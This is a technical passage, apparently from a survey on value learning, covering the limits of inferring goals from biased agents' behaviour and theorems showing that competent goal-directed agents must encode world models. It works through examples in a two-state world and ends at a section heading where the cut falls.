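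If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But we would first have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the variables in a brain have no labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes raised the same problem, guessing that even a perfect model of a brain wouldn't help without a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Internal data can therefore distinguish pairs that behaviour can't, but we need assumptions to interpret it too.

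### Learning the planner from data

If no one can list all human biases, a neural network might be able to learn them. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated agents on a grid of good and bad squares. Some agents were overconfident about where their moves would take them, and some were underconfident. One planned only a few steps ahead, and others gave in to nearby temptations or took long detours to avoid them.

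The learned planner was a value iteration network, whose layers imitate rounds of value iteration but whose details can change during training. Since gradients can pass through the whole network, the same method can adjust the planner to fit a known reward or adjust the reward to fit a known planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then needed one more assumption to avoid the impossibility result, and tried two:

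- The observer knows the agent's reward in some of the tasks. The network learns the planner from those tasks, and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The agent is close to optimal. The planner and the rewards are learned together, but training pulls the planner towards optimality, which is meant to keep it away from the negated solution.

Learning the planner sometimes led to more accurate inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that a middle ground between learned planners and known human biases would work best for the foreseeable future.

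That was in 2019, and the main obstacle was the accuracy of one kind of network. Better networks could remove that obstacle, but the extra assumption would still be necessary. Knowing someone's reward in some tasks is probably the more useful of the two assumptions, because it allows for large biases. But it helps with other tasks only if the person has the same biases in them. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task.

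### Weighing competence against simplicity

Another approach is to prefer goals that the agent pursues well. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 research programme on AI alignment, would infer a person's goal from an AI system's model of that person. It simplifies Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal and borrows its measure of competence from her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism. An agent's competence at a goal depends on how rarely a random policy would do at least as well. Combining this with a preference for simple goals gives each reward a weight of

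$$w(r) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(r)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\pi' \text{ does at least as well as } \pi \text{ under } r\,\big]}$$

where π is the observed policy and π′ is a random one.

In the two-state world, suppose the random policy is equally likely to be any of the four that take a fixed action in each state. Under the true reward, the observed policy is the best of the four, so the probability that a random policy does at least as well is 1/4, and the reward's weight is multiplied by 4. Under the zero reward all four policies tie, and under the negated reward the observed policy is the worst, so the probability is 1 and the weight doesn't change in either case. The reward for copying the agent also has its weight multiplied by 4, so only its complexity can make it less likely than the true reward.

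That takes a larger world. With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million fixed policies, so being the best one counts for 20 bits. A reward for a single action in a single state takes about 5 bits to describe, since there are 40 possibilities. The copying reward takes 20 bits, because it has to list an action for every state. If the observed policy is the only optimal one for the simple reward, the simple reward outweighs the copying reward by about 26,000 to 1. Competence and simplicity together deal with all three degenerate pairs, but neither does so alone.

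A biased agent's goal is harder to infer. *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that lower competence will usually explain irrational behaviour better than complicated exceptions in the goal, but the result can depend on how competence is weighed against complexity. Suppose mistakes in two of the ten states leave the agent only in the top thousandth of policies. The simple reward now gets a weight of 1,000/40 = 25. A reward with two extra terms that turn these mistakes into optimal actions makes the agent look perfect again, but multiplies the complexity penalty by at least 40 × 40, for a weight of about 16. Raising the competence factor to the power of 1.1 would reverse the order, giving the simple reward about 50 and the complicated one about 66. The proposal suggests tuning this trade-off on simpler agents whose goals are known, but people may need a different setting.

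The proposal lists other difficulties. People might be rather bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse, in which case the method would find some other goal that they happen to serve well. A search for competent agents with simple goals could also turn up chess programs or thermostats, so the method has to pick out the right person first. Nobody yet knows how to find the agents represented inside a neural network's world model.

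### Assuming the wrong planner

In practice, most observers assume a standard behavioural model and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors are harmless for each model. The observer's model is robust to the agent following a different model if every reward that the observer could infer is equivalent to the true reward. The same must hold when the observer's model is correct, and the model must allow every policy that the agent could follow. "Equivalent" can mean either that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or that they rank all policies in the same order.

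| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must be right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often (Theorem 56) | Only a wrong β (Theorem 57) |
| Soft-Q | No simple description | Only a wrong β (Theorem 59) |
| Optimal | None (Theorem 58) | None (Theorem 58) |

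Suppose an agent in the two-state world takes the best action nine times in ten, regardless of how much better it is than the other action. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 will infer that the difference in value between the actions is log(9)/5 ≈ 0.44 in both states, when it is really 0.72 in state 0 and 0.17 in state 1. The inferred reward still has the right optimal policy, as Theorem 56 guarantees, but it misranks some suboptimal policies. For example, starting from state 0, "always *a*" has a true value of 2.41, while a policy that takes *b* in state 1 and takes *a* only 70% of the time in state 0 has a true value of 2.17. Under the inferred reward, the second policy's value is higher by 0.73, because that reward understates the loss from mistakes in state 0 and overstates the loss from mistakes in state 1.

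An observer who mixes up the two kinds of softmax can even get the best action wrong. Suppose taking *b* in state 1 carries a penalty of 0.19. It is still better than *a* there, by 0.008, but a soft-Q agent with β = 5 takes *a* about 52% of the time, because *a* more often leaves it in state 1, where it can randomise with little loss of reward. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that *a* is better.

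An observer who uses the optimality model assumes that the agent takes all the best actions and no others, and so will misread any agent that does anything else. Softmax models tolerate some error about how the agent plans because they also use how often the agent takes each action, and some of that information doesn't affect which policies are best.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harms inference of the goal much more than the irrationality itself does. Some biases even help an observer who knows about them. In one of their examples, a rational agent walks away from a dangerous hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so its path reveals nothing about those rewards. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one is larger.

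### When the error is small

These theorems require an exactly correct ranking, so we can't tell from them how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate therefore also consider agents whose policy is always close to the one the observer's model predicts. They prove that the inferred reward is then guaranteed to be close to the true one if and only if the model maps very different rewards to noticeably different policies (Theorem 71). No continuous behavioural model meets this condition if we measure the difference between rewards by the STARC distance, which ignores their size (Theorem 72).

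The problem comes from very small rewards. If the rewards in the two-state world are multiplied by 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 5 takes *a* in state 0 about 50.9% of the time. If the reward for *a* is −0.01 instead, it does so 48.8% of the time. An error of about two percentage points in the model can therefore lead to inferring the opposite reward, and with rewards ten times smaller, 0.2 points would be enough. Skalse and Abate point out that such tiny rewards are unlikely in practice, and suggest setting a minimum size. An agent's goal is much harder to misread in this way when its rewards are large.

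Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward. But the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error if the human policy is log-concave, a condition that roughly rules out several separate rewards fitting the data almost equally well. In their experiments with several biases and environments, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model of the human became more accurate. So better models of people seem worth building even though none will be exactly right.

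### Wrong discounting

Many observers pick a discount factor more or less arbitrarily. Theorem 63 implies that for all three standard models, any error in the discount factor can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes next. Theorem 74 adds that the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can be 0.5 or arbitrarily close to it, however small the error. (Similar theorems cover an observer who is wrong about the transition function.)

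The reason is potential shaping, as it was when the discount factor changed after the reward had been learned. Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.8 and the observer assumes 0.79. Planning with the inferred reward at 0.79 has the same problem as before. Planning with it at 0.8 doesn't help either, because the observer's method leaves potential shaping with 0.79 undetermined, and this shaping changes which policies are optimal at 0.8.

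A large error can lead to the wrong choice of action even if the observer knows some of the rewards. Suppose the observer of our softmax agent assumes a discount factor of zero and knows that *b* has zero reward in both states. They will conclude that *a* has a reward of −0.155 in state 1, but the agent actually avoids *a* there because *b* is more likely to lead back to state 0. If *b*'s chance of leading back to state 0 then falls to 0.20, a planner that uses the inferred reward will keep taking *b* even with the correct discount factor, although *a* is now better.

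### Agents whose preferences change over time

There may be no discount factor that correctly describes how people plan. Given a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, most people prefer to wait for the $110, but some of them will take the $100 once the 30 days have passed. Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, but hyperbolic discounting can, because it multiplies a reward that is $t$ steps away by 1/(1 + kt) for some positive constant $k$, and this multiplier falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

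Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With $k$ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it beats going home. After buying the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. What the agent does depends on how it deals with the conflict:

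- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent doesn't foresee its change of mind. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, and never buys the membership.

If an observer assumed that the naive agent plans optimally and discounts exponentially, they would have to conclude that it likes buying gym memberships or likes going home from gyms.

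Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each agent for environments that always end after a limited number of steps. Even if the observer knows the discount function and which kind of agent it is, the behaviour of naive and sophisticated agents determines the reward only up to a modified form of shaping, which again shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount (Theorems 6 and 7). An observer can compute this modified shaping by working backwards from the end, although it has no simple formula like the one for ordinary shaping. The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is still unknown.

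Someone who wants to help such an agent might prefer to plan with consistent, exponential discounting. Theorem 9 shows that the agent's behaviour usually doesn't contain enough information for this. Unless the agent's discounting over the first step matches γ, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. With $k$ = 1, the first step matches only if γ is 0.5. Even then, after two steps the agent's discount factor is 1/3, while the exponential one is 0.25. Theorem 8 shows that this mismatch causes the same problem in some environments with at least three states. These results assume that the observer knows how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate leave the effects of getting the discount function wrong to future work.

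### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

An observer can avoid specifying how agents plan by assuming only a limit on how far each agent falls short of optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study several imperfect agents with a shared goal. The observer chooses a number ε for each agent and keeps only the rewards under which every agent's policy is within its ε of optimal. To make these limits meaningful, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, and they multiply values by 1 − γ.

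On this scale, "always *a*" in the two-state world is 0.086 short of optimal from state 0 under the true reward. If the observer sets a limit of 0.09 on this shortfall, the true reward passes. The negated reward, rescaled to 1/3 for everything except *a* in state 0, fails because "always *a*" is 0.16 short of optimal under it. So we can rule out the negated reward from a single imperfect agent if we know roughly how good the agent is. A constant reward passes for any agent, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to avoid choosing it.

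Adding an agent never enlarges the set of rewards, and is sure to shrink it if the new agent spends enough time, relative to its declared limit, on state-action pairs that none of the others visited. Kim and colleagues also bound how far a policy that is optimal for any remaining reward can fall short. This bound is small if some mixture of the agents is almost optimal and their declared limits are small. A second result holds even if no agent or mixture is nearly optimal, but it requires the agents to be varied enough that each seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one declared limit. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods, one based on softmax behaviour and one on ranking the agents, keep making an error of fixed size even as the first bound approaches zero.

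However, the observer has to choose the limits, and one that is too tight can exclude the true reward. A limit of 0.05 for "always *a*" would have excluded it here. Like a known reward in some tasks or a preference for competent explanations, a declared limit is a normative assumption about how well agents pursue their goals. It assumes less than a full behavioural model does, and an observer who is unsure can choose a looser limit, which leaves a larger set of possible rewards.

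## Recovering the world model from an agent that pursues many goals

If an agent is good at reaching its goals, its choices can also reveal how its world works. When a villager who wants to cross a river ignores the ford and walks a mile to the bridge, the ford is probably dangerous.

One such choice reveals little, and even a full policy for one goal contains far fewer numbers than there are unknown transition probabilities, as the first section showed. Richens and colleagues therefore use many goals, and prove that if the agent is competent enough, its choices determine every transition probability to within a known error.

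### Goals, depth and competence

The agent's goals are instructions, not rewards. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, can remember everything that has happened, and never randomises its actions.

A sub-goal consists of a set of states or actions and a time, either now, the next step, or eventually. The agent has to complete a sequence of sub-goals in order. For example, a cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually and then turn on the dishwasher at the next step. If it reaches the kitchen and does something else, it has failed, and it can't leave and come back to try again. A goal can also consist of several sequences joined by "or", and the agent succeeds if it completes any one. The depth of a goal is the number of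 sub-goals in its longest sequence.

Two numbers describe the agent's competence, a maximum depth $n$ and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's policy π must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\text{success}\mid\pi')$$

The agent's success rate is measured against that of the best possible agent. An agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, so if the best agent reaches some goal only 10% of the time, 5% is enough. The condition concerns only how often the agent succeeds, and doesn't require its preferences or beliefs to be rational in any other way.

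Theorem 1 states that for $n$ > 1, such a policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\big|\hat P-P\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

At a depth of 101, this gives the following limits.

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
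| 0.01 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.020 |

Halving the error takes goals about four times as deep. An agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal agent has an error bound only 1.4 times as large.

### Asking the agent to bet

The proof of the theorem is an algorithm. Suppose an observer of the two-state world wants to know how often *b* leads from state 1 to state 0. (The answer is 0.67.) The observer finds the agent in state 0 and gives it a goal with two options:

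- Take *a* now. Then try *b* in state 1 ten times, and end up in state 0 on at most $k$ of those tries.
- Take *b* now. Then make the same ten tries, and end up in state 0 on more than $k$ of them.

The agent can't influence how a try turns out. It can only return to state 1 after each try, which it can always do eventually because there is no deadline. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution. The agent's only real decision is which option to bet on, and its first action shows its choice.

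| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Perfect agent's first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | *b* |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.57 | *b* |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.31 | *a* |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.11 | *a* |

The perfect agent switches at $k$ = 7, the median number of successes. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.70. The published pseudocode first subtracts a half from the count, which gives 0.65. The agent never has to make the ten tries, because an observer who can query the policy needs only the first action under each goal.

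Each answer can halve the remaining range, as with the lotteries in the section on changed environments, so we don't need to test every value of $k$. With 50 tries, six goals are enough for one transition. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 free transition probabilities, so recovering them all would take 11,400 goals.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong count. With δ = 0.5, it can bet on an option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. So it might switch at $k$ = 6, where the chances are 0.43 and 0.57. But it can't switch at 5, because 0.21 is less than half of 0.79, and it can't wait until 8, because it would then be betting on the 0.31 option at $k$ = 7, and 0.31 is less than half of 0.69.

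In general, let $X$ be the number of successes in $N$ tries and $k^{*}$ the count at which the agent switches. Its bets at $k^{*}$ and at $k^{*}-1$ imply

$$\Pr(X\le k^{*})\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr(X\ge k^{*})\ge\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

So $k^{*}$ can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that $X$ is at least $t$ standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. Combining this with the two conditions puts $k^{*}$ within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the mean. The mean is $NP$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$, so dividing by $N$ gives

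$$\left|\frac{k^{*}}{N}-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}$$

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the first action adds one more. With $N$ tries, the depth is $n$ = 2$N$ + 1, and substituting this gives Theorem 1.

The bound is loose for very good agents. A perfect agent switches at the median, which is never more than one away from the mean, so its error after 50 tries is at most 0.02, while the bound gives 0.07. Richens and colleagues show that the error is of order δ/√n + 1/n when δ is small and $n$ is large.

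Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that generalise to long tasks need an internal world model, because learning such a policy means learning the transition probabilities too. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. The theorem requires competence only at the betting goals, not at every goal of depth $n$, but these goals are almost direct questions about probabilities. The theorem therefore implies little about an agent that is excellent at cleaning kitchens and repairing machines but bad at guessing whether something will happen more than 31 times in 50.

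### Rare transitions

The error bound of 0.014 doesn't exclude a probability of zero for a transition that happens 1% of the time. A perfect agent with 50 tries bets that the transition will never occur, because the chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. The algorithm then returns zero. The agent doesn't bet on at least one occurrence until it has 69 tries, which is a depth of 139. With δ = 0.5, it might not do so until it has 110 tries. The algorithm recovers probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 without error.

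Richens and colleagues infer that agents with a limited depth, or with some failures, don't have to learn the rarest transitions. That must be right for transitions that are rare enough, but other goals can reveal a 1% transition at a much lower depth. If the observer has already found a transition with probability 0.5, they can let the agent choose between making the rare transition happen on a single try and making the common one happen $m$ times in a row. A perfect agent prefers a run of six (probability 0.016) to the rare transition, but prefers the rare transition to a run of seven (probability 0.008). The rare transition's probability must therefore lie between 0.008 and 0.016, and the longest goal needed to show this has a depth of only 15. So an agent that is perfect at all goals of depth 101 must know about this transition, even though the theorem's algorithm misses it.

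### Agents that only look one step ahead

Suppose that all of the agent's goals concern the next state, and that it always takes the action most likely to achieve them. By Theorem 2, its policy then implies no bounds on any single transition probability other than 0 and 1.

In the two-state world, an agent in state 0 that wants to be in state 0 at the next step will take *b*. The observer learns only that *b* is at least as likely as *a* to lead there. The probabilities could be 0.75 for *b* and 0.30 for *a*, or 0.02 and 0.01, or they could be equal. The proof uses the case of equal probabilities. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were, so every value of a probability is compatible with every policy.

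These one-step goals only compare different actions. The betting goals also compare different outcomes of the same action, which is how they reveal the size of a probability.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. In this algorithm, the agent chooses between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. For *b* in state 1 of the two-state world, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.018, three failures in a row 0.036, and four failures 0.012. Offered ten successes as the alternative, a perfect agent therefore bets on three failures but not on four. Taking 3.5 failures as the point where the two runs are equally likely and solving p¹⁰ = (1 − p)³·⁵ gives an estimate of 0.675 for p, the probability of success.

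Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a sample of 500 to 10,000 random steps and planned with those estimates. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities for ten agents at each amount of training.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
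| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves, because an agent that has seen little of its world has wrong beliefs about it, and asking more questions only reveals those beliefs more precisely.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth $n$ at which each agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%, and the models' average error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a fairly accurate model in practice. The experiment is a weak test of whether capable agents need world models,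 since these agents had explicit ones from the start.

### The true world or the agent's beliefs

Suppose that *b*'s chance of leading from state 1 to state 0 falls from 0.67 to 0.45, as in the section on changed environments, but the agent doesn't notice. It still switches its bet at $k$ = 7, so the observer's estimate is still 0.70, which is close to the 0.67 the agent believes but far from the true 0.45.

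The theorem still holds here, because the agent is no longer competent. At $k$ = 6 it bets on an option whose probability is now 0.10, while the other's is 0.90. Its failure rate is therefore at least 0.89. At that rate, with ten tries, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.47.

An observer who wants the subjective world model can use a different assumption. Richens and colleagues replace success in the real world with success as the agent itself would predict it:

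$$P_{\mathcal M}(\text{success}\mid\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}P_{\mathcal M}(\text{success}\mid\pi')$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the agent's own model. The same algorithm then recovers $\mathcal M$, with the same error bound. This asks for less than Savage's theorem, a classic result that derives both beliefs and goals from choices, since the agent may be an imperfect planner. But it takes for granted that the agent has a world model, so it can't be used to show that there is one.

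An observer who infers 0.70 has learned about the world if we assume the agent succeeds in it, and about the agent's beliefs if we assume the agent plans consistently with them. If both assumptions hold, those beliefs must be approximately correct.

Even when the agent is competent, Theorem 1 shows only that its policy contains the information in a world model. The agent might not use that information to plan, and it might know more than its choices reveal. If it understands its world but plans badly, the algorithm can fail to recover a world model that studying the agent's internal workings would uncover.

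### Regulators and causal models

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the paper's title and summary are badly misleading, because Conant and Ashby don't use "making a model" in its usual sense.

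According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that under several strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby count this policy as the model because it assigns an action to each state, though it may assign the same action to every state. In the two-state world, an agent that only wants to be in state 0 should always take *b*. This policy is deterministic, but nobody could infer from it that *b* leads from state 1 to state 0 with probability 0.67. Theorem 1 concerns a model in a much stronger sense, one that can predict what will happen next.

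*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment instead of the goal. It proves that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Such a model also predicts what happens when something from outside the environment interferes with it.

Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose each state records both the air pressure and the reading on a barometer, and the pressure determines the reading within the same time step. The transition function gives the probability of every combination of pressure and reading, and an agent needs nothing else to plan for any goal. But the same probabilities could arise if the reading determined the pressure. If none of the agent's actions can move the barometer's needle, the direction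 of causation makes no difference to its plans. The direction matters once someone jams the needle, because only an agent that knows it can tell that jamming the needle won't affect the air pressure.

### Random and partly blind agents

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

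If the agent randomises, the observer looks for the count at which *a* becomes the more likely first action. This works only if δ is below 0.5. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets succeeds exactly half the time whatever the probabilities are, so it meets the standard for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about its world. Below that limit, the error after $N$ tries is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

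With 50 tries and a true probability of 0.5, this is 0.11 for δ = 0 and 0.18 for δ = 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for an agent known to be deterministic. A deterministic agent's choices are more informative because it has to commit to one of the bets.

The same bound holds for an agent that can't see which state it is in, even if all states look identical to it, because the betting goals require hardly any navigation and only the first action requires any knowledge. A blind agent that moves at random will eventually make all of its tries, and the outcomes are as likely as they would be for an agent that can see, though the blind agent may not notice when it completes the goal.

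The result depends on the goals having no deadline and referring to the true states rather than to what the agent observes. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If all states look the same and every goal is about observations, an agent can perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities.

Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, get a stronger result with a different kind of goal by assuming that the environment restarts from time to time. The restarts let an observer recreate the same history and query the agent about it repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The observer can also use histories that lead to approximately the same belief about the hidden state,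 which adds only a small error and reduces the number of samples exponentially compared with recreating a history exactly.

### Simpler goals with tiny probabilities

Written out in full, a betting goal such as "at most 25 successes in 50 tries" lists every order in which that could happen, and the two options together cover 2⁵⁰ orders, about a quadrillion. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures, are enough. These goals are much like those in Richens and colleagues' experiment. For a deterministic agent with δ below 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the δ/√n in the original result.

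Runs work better than counts for imperfect agents because each further failure multiplies the probability of the run by 1 − P. An agent with δ = 0.5 can choose an option that is half as likely as the other, but when the chance of failure is 0.33, one extra failure changes the probability by more than a factor of two. The point at which the agent switches options can therefore be off by only about one failure, however long the runs are. When the agent bets on counts, the range of acceptable switching points widens as the number of tries grows.

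These goals are simpler to write down but almost impossible to achieve. A run of 100 successes at 0.67 each has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The agent would have to choose sensibly between outcomes it will never see, and neither training nor testing could show whether it does. With the counting goals, by contrast, one of the two options always has a probability of at least one half.

### Agents that are competent only in places

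By Theorem 1, any failure rate below 1 allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the depth is large enough. But *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an imperfect agent can't keep the same failure rate as its goals get longer. If its chance of achieving some goal is 95% of the best possible, then its chance of achieving that goal 14 times in a row is less than half of the best possible.

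Their proof requires the agent to handle each repetition of a goal just as it handles the goal by itself, and an agent could in principle be careless about a short goal and perfect at the long one. Still, errors usually do accumulate. Suppose an agent's relative chance of success falls by 1% with each sub-goal, so that 1 − δ is 0.99ⁿ for a goal of depth n. For a true probability of 0.5, Theorem 1's bound then reaches its minimum of 0.12 at a depth of about 100, and longer goals make the guarantee worse. At a depth of 500, the bound is 0.39.

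Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time, which they call structural certification. The agent bets on whether a transition will occur exactly $r$ times or exactly $r$ + 1 times in $N$ tries. For *b* in state 1, with ten tries, a perfect agent starts to prefer the lower count at $r$ = 7, and the estimate is 7.5/11 ≈ 0.68. For a transition that passes the check, the error is at most

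$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

Here is how this compares with Theorem 1 for 50 tries and a true probability of 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Theorem 1 | Structural certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The new bound is better for agents that make few mistakes and worse for the rest. Neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so an agent with some tolerance for error can choose either one over a wide range. Extra tries don't remove the error this causes.

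A more serious limitation of certification is that the observer must already know a transition's true probability, because deciding whether the transition passes means comparing that probability with the range implied by the agent's bets. Lu and colleagues suggest taking the true probability from a simulator or logged data. An observer can therefore use the method to check what an agent knows about a familiar world, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

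In Lu and colleagues' tests on a world with 20 states and 5 actions, 29% of transitions passed with 100 tries and δ = 0.1, and only 7% passed with δ = 0.01. The estimates for transitions that passed were much more accurate than the others, as expected, because the filter selects for agreement with the truth. A test in a 625-cell maze is more informative. The agent consistently fetched a key and unlocked a door when they placed these at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

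### When competence is only assumed

An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent is competent may recover a false model in which the agent's behaviour is optimal. The agent that missed the change in *b* would be perfect in a world where the probability was still 0.67, so the observer cannot tell from its choices that the probability has changed. For goals that concern only states, there is always a model that makes the agent look perfect, because if every action had the same effects, no policy could do better than any other.

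Lu and colleagues work out how wrong such a model must be. Suppose the agent falls short of the best possible success rate by more than a fraction γ at some goal that ends within $n$ steps, and let $M$ be that best rate. Then any model in which the agent falls short by at most δ, where δ is less than γ, must misplace more than

$$\frac{(\gamma-\delta)\,M}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

of the probability for at least one action in one state. If γ is 0.8, δ is 0.1, $M$ is 0.9 and the goal takes ten steps, that is about 3 percentage points. It is only a minimum, and the actual error can be much larger. The agent that missed the change implies a probability that is wrong by 22 points.

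So the observer needs evidence of competence that doesn't come from the recovered model. For the counting goals, the observer can get it by watching the agent pursue them. Since no agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, one that succeeds at least half the time at every such goal must have a failure rate of at most 0.5, whatever the transition probabilities are. With 50 tries, this guarantees an error of at most 0.10.

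But an observer who watches 50 tries can simply count how often the transition occurs, with a typical error of at most about 0.07. So for a world that we can observe ourselves, the theorem is more useful for finding out what an agent must know than for finding out about the world. To learn about parts that we can't observe, we would have to assume that the agent is as competent there as it is where we can check.

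## Which world models lead to the same optimal actions

Suppose an agent acts optimally for any reward we give it, and we see its best actions but not their values. Batra proves that even if we tried every reward of the form $r(s,a)$, we could not determine the transition function, and works out exactly which transition functions would remain possible.

The two worlds below are an example. With a discount factor of 0.8, they have the same optimal actions for every reward $r(s,a)$.

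| State | Action | Chance of moving to state 0, original world | Chance of moving to state 0, second world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *a* | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0 | *b* | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | *a* | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | *b* | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The choice between *a* and *b* depends on the immediate rewards, how much more likely *b* is to lead to state 0, and how much more state 0 is worth than state 1. From state 0, *b* increases the chance of reaching state 0 by 0.45 in the first world and 0.50 in the second. From state 1, the increases are 0.27 and 0.30. Both increases are 1/0.9 times as large in the second world, but the difference in value between the states is 0.9 times as large, whatever the reward and the policy, so the two changes cancel.

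Here are the results for the policy "always *a*" under the usual reward of 1 for *a* in state 0.

| | Original world | Second world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of state 0 | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| Value of state 1 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| Difference in value | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Advantage of *b* in state 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Advantage of *b* in state 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

An observer who could see the agent's values would notice the difference, but one who sees only its actions can't.

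### The matrix that connects the two worlds

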